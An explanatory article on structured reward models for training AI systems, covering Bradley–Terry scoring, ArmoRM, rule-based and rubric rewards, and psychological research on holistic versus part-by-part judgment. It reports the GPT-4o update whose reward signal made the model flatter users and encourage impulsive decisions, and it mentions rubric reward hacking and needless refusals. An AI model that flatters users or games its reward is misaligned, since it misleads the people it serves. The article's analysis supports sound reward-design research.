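# What the psychology of evaluative judgment implies for the design of structured reward models

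## What does a structured reward model assume about human judgment?

A reward model scores an AI system's answers, and developers use those scores to train the system. They use a reward model when they cannot write a rule for what makes an answer good. A program can check whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, but it cannot check in the same way whether an explanation is clear or a condolence note is kind. People can usually tell which of two notes is kinder, and a reward model learns to predict such judgments. It then scores the answers produced in training, which are too numerous for people to read.

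Most reward models give each answer a single overall score. A structured reward model (some researchers call it "factored") scores several attributes separately, such as accuracy and clarity, and then combines the scores. This design resembles the common-sense view that a careful person judges something by looking at its parts, deciding how much each one matters, and adding them up. That view is a folk theory, an account of how the mind works that people hold whether or not it is true. Psychologists have been testing parts of it since at least the 1950s.

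### From comparisons to a score

Training begins with a collection of prompts. For each prompt, a language model writes two or more answers, and an annotator, usually a paid worker with detailed written instructions, judges them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes some projects that asked annotators to choose between two answers, and others that asked them to score each of six or more answers from 1 to 5 and then rank them all. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, almost everyone trains on comparisons between answers, reduced to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, and keeps the ratings of individual answers as supplementary data.

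A comparison is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge choosing answer A over answer B depends on the two scores like this:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

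To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and attach a final layer that outputs one number. The model reads the prompt with the chosen answer and produces a score $r_c$, then reads the prompt with the rejected answer and produces $r_r$. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

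If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores one point below, the penalty is about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the collection, and the finished model can score answers that no annotator has seen. The AI system then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

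Developers can also train a reward model directly on ratings, with the annotator's number as the target, or use ratings to make comparisons more informative. For Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between two answers' scores when annotators had rated one far above the other. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the gains had faded.

In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The formula assumes that a number can express people's preferences. A theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947 shows that such a number exists if the preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the conditions hold for annotators' preferences, which drift during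 labelling and shift with the framing of the question. Every reward model trained on comparisons has this problem, and a structured one also makes assumptions about what goes on inside the judgment.

### One score or several

In its simplest form a structured reward model computes

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the answer's score on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight, the number that sets how much that attribute counts. Designers can set the weights by hand, estimate them from comparisons, or have a network choose them afresh for each prompt.

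Suppose a user asks how a heat pump works. Answer A is entirely correct but long and dense. Answer B is short and easy to follow but gets a couple of things wrong. The scores below rate each attribute on a ten-point scale, where a high brevity score means a short answer.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
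| Answer B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

A wins by 0.4 when accuracy gets most of the weight, but B wins by 1.3 when the weights are equal. The attribute scores are identical, so the weights alone determine which answer the AI system learns to imitate. If clarity and brevity share the remaining weight equally, B wins when the weight on accuracy falls below about 0.54. If the totals are used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a judge picks A is 60% under the first set of weights and 21% under the second.

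One could object that a single-score model does the same thing implicitly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They posit an ideal list of quality attributes and an ideal list of weights behind every human comparison, and they treat the ordinary overall score as an attempt to approximate the weighted sum of those attributes. If that is right, a structured model only makes explicit what the single score compresses. But they assume the weighted sum and do not test it.

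Scoring qualities such as accuracy and brevity separately makes a reward model easier to inspect and correct. A comparison label records which answer lost but not why. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained only on such labels falls back on patterns across the whole dataset, so if winning answers tend to be detailed or polite, it may reward detail and politeness where neither matters. Explicit features let a designer look for this problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) proposes computing the correlation between each feature and the final reward as a check for bias. A designer who finds that the brevity score favours curt answers can then fix that score without changing the one for accuracy.

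The remaining reason is control. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape how the model behaves. Developers can debate and change weights they can see. These weights could also differ between users, whereas *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) points out that most reward models learn one preference function for everybody.

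These benefits don't depend on whether people judge part by part. An engineer may want separate scores just because they are easier to debug. The psychology becomes relevant when someone also claims that structure brings the reward closer to human judgment.

### Five assumptions

That further claim rests on five assumptions, and they can fail separately.

1. People can rate the attributes separately. When an annotator gives answer B an 8 for clarity, the 8 has to reflect B's clarity and not a general liking for B. Otherwise the three columns of the table hold one opinion written down three times.

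2. People have stable weights. There has to be a fact about how much accuracy counts for a given person in a given kind of task, and it has to survive a change of day or of wording. The rival possibility is that people form the preference while answering. Wang and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the weights depend on the prompt and on the particular pair of answers. That is more realistic, but it has a price. Some set of weights favours A and another favours B, so a theory that may pick new weights for every pair can accommodate either verdict and predicts neither.

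3. People can report their weights. A designer may ask annotators or users outright how much each attribute matters, perhaps by having them divide 100 points among the attributes. The answers are useful only if they describe what actually drives the verdicts. A designer who estimates the weights from people's choices can do without this assumption.

4. A weighted sum combines the scores properly. A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an answer that scores 0 for accuracy and 10 for both clarity and brevity totals 4.0. An answer that scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for each of the others totals 3.8. The completely wrong answer wins, and it is fair to doubt that many people would agree.

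5. The stages match how people judge. The model scores the parts first and derives the verdict from them. A person might instead reach the verdict at once and find the reasons afterwards. The formula could still predict what that person chooses, but it would have the order of events backwards.

### Three kinds of fidelity

Whether a failure among the five matters depends on what "faithful to human judgment" means, and it can mean three things. A reward model has predictive fidelity if its verdicts match people's verdicts. It has process fidelity if it reaches its verdicts the way people do. It has normative fidelity if its verdicts match what people would endorse after checking the facts and thinking the matter over. Developers mostly measure predictive fidelity. In the early systems that Lambert and colleagues surveyed, reward models agreed with human judges on roughly 60 to 75% of comparisons.

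The heat-pump answers are enough to distinguish the three. An annotator who looks only at accuracy and stops as soon as one answer is ahead picks A. The weighted sum with 0.6 on accuracy also picks A, so its prediction is right even though she never weighed anything. If she then compares A with an answer C that scores 8, 9 and 9, she still picks A, but the weighted sum favors C by 8.4 to 7.2. The mismatch in process didn't affect the first prediction, but it makes the second one wrong. A model can also copy the procedure and get the verdict wrong. This can happen if a second annotator really does score the three attributes and add them up with 0.6 on accuracy, while the model follows the same stages with equal weights.

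A third annotator, in a hurry, might choose B because it reads well, without checking the facts. If shown the errors in B, this annotator would reverse the choice. A reward model that scores readability and ignores the facts would predict the hurried choice and reach it in much the same way, so it would have predictive and process fidelity but not normative fidelity. A model that picked A would fail to predict the hurried choice but would match the one the annotator would make after seeing the errors.

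Psychologists have long distinguished between predicting a person's judgments and explaining how the person makes them. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted a weighted sum to the ratings of a judge who had estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The sum correlated 0.95 with the judge's ratings, which was about as high as any model could reach, because the judge was not perfectly consistent between sessions. Hoffman nevertheless warned that even perfect prediction would not show that the model matched the judge's mental process. For positive numbers, $X + Y$ and $\sqrt{X^2 + 2XY + Y^2}$ always give the same result, so nobody could tell from the judge's ratings which one the judge was computing. Hoffman's word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but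 differ in crystal structure. Dhami and Harries (2001), in *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement*, later found that a weighted sum fitted physicians' judgments as well as a simple rule in which other cues cannot outweigh a strong one.

Hoffman was content with a model that predicts people's judgments, but in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) also want the model to reflect how people reach them. They study the allocation of donor kidneys, where some people consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. A weighted sum of the raw numbers cannot express that rule. A neural network might reproduce it but would not reveal that it had. They add that people affected by high-stakes decisions often expect an AI system to justify itself much as a person would, which a model with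 the right outputs and the wrong reasons cannot honestly do.

AI judges that write out their reasons show the same split between verdicts and reasons. Wang and colleagues studied reward models that write a short critique of two answers before naming the better one. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model picked the right answer because it judged both to be factually correct and one to be better structured. The human critic picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors. The rate of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model. A critique counted as flawed if it did not match one written by a human, so these rates measure process fidelity only to the extent that people's written reasons are their real ones.

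The clearest case of the normative kind comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update's training had included an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behavior that OpenAI's published specification discourages. Users had liked the model in trials before the release, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The company went with the users, then reversed the decision within days and called it wrong. Its early diagnosis was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

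## How do the main designs turn separate scores into one reward?

In the heat-pump table, the attribute scores and weights were given. A working reward model needs a source for both, and the main designs differ mostly in which sources they use. Weights can come from designers or from comparisons, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two other sources: correlations among the criteria, and adjustment during training. Whatever the source, the last step is usually to add up the weighted scores.

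### One output per attribute

ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), has 19 outputs where most reward models have one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from an existing single-score reward model, a version of Meta's small Llama 3 8B language model. They froze its parameters and fitted 19 new outputs on top, each of which learned to predict one kind of numerical rating.

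The ratings came from eight datasets. In one, HelpSteer, 200 annotators in the United States rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In another, UltraFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the answers. Five of the outputs concern computer code, and one predicts whether an answer is safe. Helpfulness appears twice because the HelpSteer annotators and GPT-4 followed different instructions, and the team chose not to merge their ratings.

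Two of the 19 scores, UltraFeedback's "overall score" and a rating of "overall quality", rate the response as a whole rather than a specific attribute. A weighted sum that put most of its weight on those two would be mostly a holistic judgment.

Most of the 19 scores rise with the length of the answer, so adding them up would favor long answers. To prevent this, the team subtracts a share of the verbosity score from each score:

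$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. Suppose a long answer scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity, a short answer scores 0.74 and 0.40, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Subtracting $\lambda$ times verbosity gives corrected helpfulness scores of 0.62 and 0.66, so the short answer now ranks higher. The same $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, so a long answer is penalized even when the user asked for a thorough one.

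The weights come from a gating network, a small neural network that reads the main model's internal representation of the prompt. It outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that sum to 1. The reward is then

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(\text{prompt})\; r_i'$$

The team trained the gating network on ten datasets of comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The network learns the weights that best reproduce the recorded choices, some of which come from GPT-4's ratings rather than from people. Ideally, it will give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when a student wants help with algebra.

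Because the weights depend only on the prompt, two answers to the same question are always scored with the same weights. This avoids the problem that weights chosen anew for every pair can justify any verdict. The gating network lets the importance of accuracy vary by task, but it still depends on the ratings being separate, because no choice of weights can remove a general liking that has influenced all 19 scores.

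Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the directions in ArmoRM's internal activity that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.92 in a single-score model of the same size. The components that contributed most to the reward also varied more from one attribute to another in ArmoRM. The separate outputs may therefore have made the attributes somewhat more distinct inside the model, though nothing close to independent. The two models also had different training, which may explain some of the difference.

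ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The single-score model it started from scored 83.6. ArmoRM improved most on reasoning and hard chat questions and did slightly worse on ordinary chat. But it had also received further training on ratings and comparisons, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from its structure.

Variants of the design are still in use. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a reward model for Turkish legal text with five attribute outputs and weights that depend on the prompt. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) adds an output for overall preference to the attribute outputs, on the assumption that overall preference and the combined attribute scores tend to rise together.

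Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, went back to fixed weights, partly because a gating network makes it hard to see how much each attribute matters. Their model scores answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. It sets each weight from the entropy $H_k$ of the rule's ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

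If one rule's entropy is 2 units higher than another's, it gets about 37% as much weight. This design penalizes entropy because rules with evenly spread ratings were worse at picking the answer people preferred. Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 in one dataset and −0.84 in another. The weights measure how informative a rule's ratings are, not how much people care about the rule. People might care a great deal about a rule that gets a small weight because the language model doing the rating applies it badly.

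### Yes-or-no rules with fitted weights

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) addressed a narrower problem in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They were working at OpenAI on a chatbot that should refuse certain requests, in a certain style, without refusing harmless ones. Annotators did not judge this reliably. When ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, some favored those that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

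The team broke a written safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, which they call propositions, such as that it contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it uses judgmental language. A language model grades each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a score between 0 and 1. The researchers labeled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader they tried then judged 94% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 44%.

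They split up the policy because, in their experience, language models are more accurate at checking one specific thing than at rating a reply against a long policy. This could be true of language models even if people judge replies as wholes.

Some of the scores combine several propositions. In a simplified version, an ideal refusal must decline the request, withhold the forbidden content and avoid a judgmental tone, and the score is the product of the grader's probabilities for these three propositions. If the grader is 95% sure of each of the first two but only 10% sure that the tone is acceptable, the score is 0.09. A judgmental tone therefore brings the score close to zero however clear the refusal is, which an ordinary weighted sum would not do.

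The full reward adds these scores, written $\phi_i$, to the output of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Requests that call for a flat refusal have 20 scores, those that call for a gentler refusal have 23, and those the chatbot should fulfil have 18.

The weights come from the policy too. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four replies of known quality. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply containing the forbidden content. The policy determines their order, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that reproduce it. For each pair of replies the penalty is

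$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

which falls to zero once the better reply is at least one point ahead. With so few weights to find, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. A very high helpfulness score could still outweigh a broken rule in principle. The fitting works against that, but only for the kinds of reply in the fitting data.

In ratings by members of the research team who knew the policy well, the chatbot trained this way avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and needless refusals 97% of the time. A chatbot trained on annotators' safety ratings never produced unsafe content but avoided needless refusals only 85% of the time. Mu and colleagues were trying to match a policy rather than the annotators' verdicts, which is closer to normative fidelity than to predictive fidelity, provided people would endorse the policy on reflection.

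### Rubrics

ArmoRM applies the same 19 attributes to every question, whereas a rubric lists what a good answer to one particular question should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions from a reference answer to each. The average rubric had seven or eight criteria. The language model labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers turned the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

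The simplest way to use a rubric is explicit aggregation. A judge, also a language model, checks the answer against each criterion separately and returns $c_j = 1$ if the answer meets it and $c_j = 0$ if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, well below the 780 needed for a full correction, because correcting too fast is risky. The table applies a shortened version of that question's rubric to two invented answers. One explains everything well but recommends the wrong dose, and the other gets the dose right but is terse.

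| Criterion | Weight | Wrong dose, full explanation | Right dose, terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
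| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.81** | **0.68** |

The answer with the wrong dose gets the higher reward. The instructions for writing the rubrics define an essential criterion as one that an answer must meet to be valid, but under the formula, missing one lowers the reward only somewhat more than missing an important criterion does.

The alternative is implicit aggregation. The judge receives the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1:

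$$r = f(\text{prompt}, \text{answer}, d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the criteria and $f$ is the judge, which is instructed to "consider all rubrics holistically". Because there are no weights to inspect, we can't tell in advance whether the judge will treat the wrong dose as disqualifying. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with implicit aggregation but consider explicit weights easier to interpret.

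The exact weights may not matter much in training. In one experiment, a model trained without importance labels scored 38.8% on a set of medical questions, against 37.2% with the labels. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. In this experiment at least, having a wide range of criteria helped more than labeling their importance.

Formulas differ in how they handle unwanted behaviors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives them negative weights, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, and raises any negative result to 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for each unwanted behavior that an answer avoids. Suppose a rubric has one wanted feature with weight 5 and one unwanted feature with weight −5. An answer with neither feature or with both scores 0 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second.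 An answer with only the unwanted feature scores 0 under either. The first formula therefore doesn't reward the AI system for avoiding the unwanted feature when the wanted one is missing.

In some recent designs, failing one criterion can cancel the credit earned on others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Under that rule, the answer above with the wrong dose would earn nothing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group.

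Criteria can also overlap. In the bicarbonate rubric, a single sentence about the danger of correcting too fast could earn credit twice, under both the partial correction and overcorrection criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes GEAR for criteria that depend on one another. GEAR adjusts the probability that an answer meets each criterion based on the related criteria, then computes the total. This relaxes the assumption that criteria are separable, which ArmoRM keeps even though its weights depend on the prompt.

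Even when the criteria don't overlap, the written weights may not show how much each one affects the reward. Many judges return graded scores rather than just 0 or 1, and they separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan and colleagues call this separation the reward gain, which is the average score of answers that meet a criterion minus the average score of answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. If two criteria have equal weights but gains of 0.9 and 0.3, the first counts three times as much as the second.

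Equalizing the criteria's gains by rescaling their scores can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this for one small judge, using the correct labels to do the rescaling, the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70% on one dataset. This happened partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Their own method limits how much any one criterion can contribute to the gap between two answers and leaves smaller differences unchanged.

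### Criteria and comments that the model writes itself

In the rubric designs above, the rubric exists before the judge starts work. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, trained a small reward model to write the criteria as well as apply them. The model first reads the question, without any answer, and lists a few criteria. It is instructed to make them "strictly orthogonal", with no overlap. It then reads an answer and, for each criterion, discusses the answer and gives it a score from 0 to 5. If the answer has merits or faults that the list missed, the model can add an item called "Other Point(s)". Finally, it considers how important the criteria are and gives an overall score from 0 to 10.

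CE-RM resembles a structured reward model until the last step. It then assigns the overall score holistically, with its own notes in context, rather than using a formula to calculate it from the criterion scores.

The order of the steps matters. If the model read each answer before writing the criteria, it might hold two answers to the same question to different standards. Hu and colleagues compared the two orders using a larger model. Writing the criteria from the question alone improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on a benchmark with two answers per question, 1.0 point with four answers, and 1.5 points with six.

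The main stage of training used about 5,700 comparisons and no human ratings of the criteria. For each question, the model writes four lists of criteria. It uses each list to score the chosen and rejected answers twice each. The list's reward is the fraction of the four pairings of these scores in which the chosen answer has the higher score. If the chosen answer gets 7 and 8 and the rejected answer gets 6 and 7.5, the chosen answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the list's reward is 0.75.

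This favors lists that lead to the right verdict, whether or not they include anything the annotator considered, so it promotes predictive fidelity but doesn't test process fidelity. The choice of list also affects the scores. The finished model's overall score had a variance of 0.44 when the model wrote a new list each time and 0.18 when it reused the same list.

The Structural Reward Model assesses answers on five dimensions without scoring each one separately. In *Structural Reward Model*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained five "side-branch" models, each of which reads the prompt and the answer and writes a short commentary. One analyzes the meaning, one supplies background on the people and things mentioned, one checks the facts, one compares the answer's style with the prompt's, and one comments on the answer's diversity and creativity. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model then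 reads the prompt, the answer and all five commentaries and outputs one number.

This isn't a structured reward model in the sense used here, despite its name, because it never scores the attributes. Any weights it gives them are implicit in the final model's parameters. A developer can read the commentaries to find out why an answer did badly, which is what Liu and colleagues want for search and recommendation systems. The developer can also remove a branch and measure the effect on performance. Removing the fact-checker lowered performance by 12 to 15% on three benchmarks, while removing the background, style or quality branch lowered it by 1 to 5%. Two of the three benchmarks test factual accuracy, so the fact-checker's larger effect partly reflects the choice of benchmarks.

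Adding all five branches raised one existing reward model's overall score from 52.0% to 63.1%. Some of that gain may come from the extra information in the commentaries rather than from the division into dimensions.

### Which assumptions each design makes

None of these designs depends on the assumption that people judge in stages. That assumption matters more for Cousins and colleagues' two-stage model of kidney allocation choices. Wang, Xiong and colleagues hope that readable scores will let people check whether a reward model's decision process resembles a human one, but they didn't check this themselves.

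The table covers the basic version of each design. "Stable weights" means that the design relies on the same set of weights for every answer to a given prompt, and possibly across prompts.

| Design | Separate ratings | Stable weights | Reportable weights | Weighted sum | Human-like stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Yes | Yes, but only within a prompt | No, learned from comparisons | Yes | No |
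| ENCORE | Yes | Yes, across all prompts | No, set by entropy | Yes | No |
| Rule-based rewards | Yes, but by an AI grader | Yes, within a type of request | No, fitted to a policy's rankings | Partly, since some scores require several conditions at once | No |
| Rubric with explicit aggregation | Yes | Yes, within a prompt | Yes, the rubric states them | Yes | No |
| Rubric with implicit aggregation | No, only separate criteria | No | Partly, as importance labels | No | No |
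| CE-RM | Yes | No, only the criteria stay fixed within a prompt | No | No | No |
| Structural Reward Model | No, only separate commentaries | No | No | No | No |

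## Do people judge better part by part or as a whole?

ArmoRM scores the parts of an answer and combines the scores with a formula. CE-RM also scores the parts but then reaches the overall score by judgment. Designers therefore have to decide whether anyone should rate the parts, and whether a formula or a person should combine the ratings. An annotator comparing the two heat-pump answers could simply pick one. She could also rate each answer's accuracy, clarity and brevity, then either pick one herself or let a weighted sum decide. If the weighted sum turns out better than the simple pick, the improvement could come from rating the parts or from combining the ratings with a formula.

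"Better" has also meant different things to different researchers. Some measured how well judgments predicted an outside outcome, such as how long a patient lived. Others measured whether raters agreed, or whether the same person gave the same judgment twice. Raters can agree and all be wrong, so only an outside outcome tests accuracy directly.

### Formula or expert

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person, such as test scores and interview ratings. The goal is to predict something that can be checked later, such as whether a student will do well. In the clinical way, an expert thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical way, a formula combines the information the same way in every case. The roughly 20 studies Meehl found generally favored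 the formula.

By the 1990s there were many more studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), reviewed 136 of them and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the clinical one. In a preface from the same year, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favored the clinician. But *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical predictions were only about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in fewer than half of the studies (33 to 47%, depending on the analysis).

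The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and what happened later, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
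| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and one of 0.28 for about 8%. The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and in many cases they had more information than the formula used. The formula's figures are somewhat generous because they are based on the assumption that an employer keeps refining the weights as data accumulate. Under a stricter estimate, which applies the weights from one group of applicants to the next, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts didn't outperform it on either.

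In eight of the 25 samples, the formula gave every score the same weight, and it did better than the experts in all eight. In the other samples, researchers often fitted the weights to the same outcomes the formula had to predict, which gave it an advantage the experts didn't have. The equal-weight formulas had no such advantage. The clearest exception among the 25 is a study of 38 students in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, against 0.54 for the formula. The faculty had seen some earlier grades that the formula left out.

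Kuncel and colleagues explain the general result with the lens model, a theory from the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which a judge can't see the outcome, only cues that point to it, such as an interview or a test score. Researchers can fit one weighted sum that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judge's verdicts from the same cues. The second sum is a model of the judge, like the one Hoffman fitted to ratings of intelligence. Judges depart from these models all the time. They might weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and hardly at all for the next.

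Researchers have repeatedly found that a formula built from an expert's past verdicts usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does. An expert may depart from the formula because of an insight, such as seeing something in an interview that makes a candidate's record unusually informative, but the part of the verdict that the formula misses typically has little or no predictive value of its own.

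This finding is encouraging for structured reward models such as ArmoRM, which learns its weights from past choices in much the same way. But it depends on having an outcome to check the judge against. If the aim is predictive fidelity, the annotator's verdict is the standard, so any departure from the formula is an error by the reward model. The finding then helps only if the departures are random, in which case a formula may predict the annotator's verdict on a second look better than the annotator's first verdict does.

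Hillel Einhorn studied both steps at once in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972). Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then almost always fatal. They rated nine features of each slide and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the nine feature ratings did, though not strongly.

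So the pathologists had seen something useful in the slides but lost it when they gave an overall rating, even though they had rated the parts first. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a rating of severity isn't quite a forecast of survival, and that Einhorn fitted the formula to survival times the pathologists hadn't seen.

### Rating the parts

Most of the evidence on formulas doesn't show whether people should rate the parts, because the experts and the formulas both used existing scores. Testing this requires comparing people who rate the parts with people who rate only the whole.

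The US National Institutes of Health once declined to adopt part-by-part ratings of grant proposals, on the grounds that nobody had tested them on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two such tests. In the first, at a scientific convention, some participants gave each talk one overall rating and others rated it on five criteria. Raters agreed more when they rated part by part in four of six sessions. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four, and also across all six sessions combined. The second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

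"Better" here means agreement, and nobody checked whether the highly rated talks were good science. Averaging may also be a simpler explanation than clearer thinking, since each rater gave five ratings instead of one, and averaging several noisy ratings usually makes the result steadier. The experiment introduced the separate ratings and the averaging together, so we can't tell whether rating the parts improved anyone's judgment or averaging alone increased agreement.

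A later set of experiments comes closer to what annotators do. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had people evaluate colleges described by four characteristics. Participants rated each college as a whole, rated each characteristic separately, and chose between two colleges at a time. The combined separate ratings tracked the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. This is a weak test, because adding up ratings of the four characteristics produces a score that tracks them almost by construction.

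The paired choices are a better test, and most reward models learn from the same kind of data. When people evaluated 10 colleges, their combined separate ratings matched their own paired choices better than their overall ratings did. With 60 colleges, this advantage disappeared. A paid annotator who works through hundreds of answers is closer to the 60-college condition.

Arkes and colleagues also asked why people like overall ratings. They suspected one reason was that an overall rating lets raters easily slip in a consideration that appeals to them but shouldn't count. In an experiment with job applicants, rating the parts generally produced a sharper distinction between the most and least relevant characteristics. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to rate the whole.

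Teachers have argued over this question for decades, and the evidence from marking is mixed. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading four pupils' written English. One group graded each of four assignments during a semester and then gave a final grade. The other received all the work at the end and gave only a final grade. Exact agreement was 66% in the first group and 46% in the second. But teachers ranked the pupils about as consistently in both groups (average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94), so the difference in agreement came mainly from where they drew the lines between grades.

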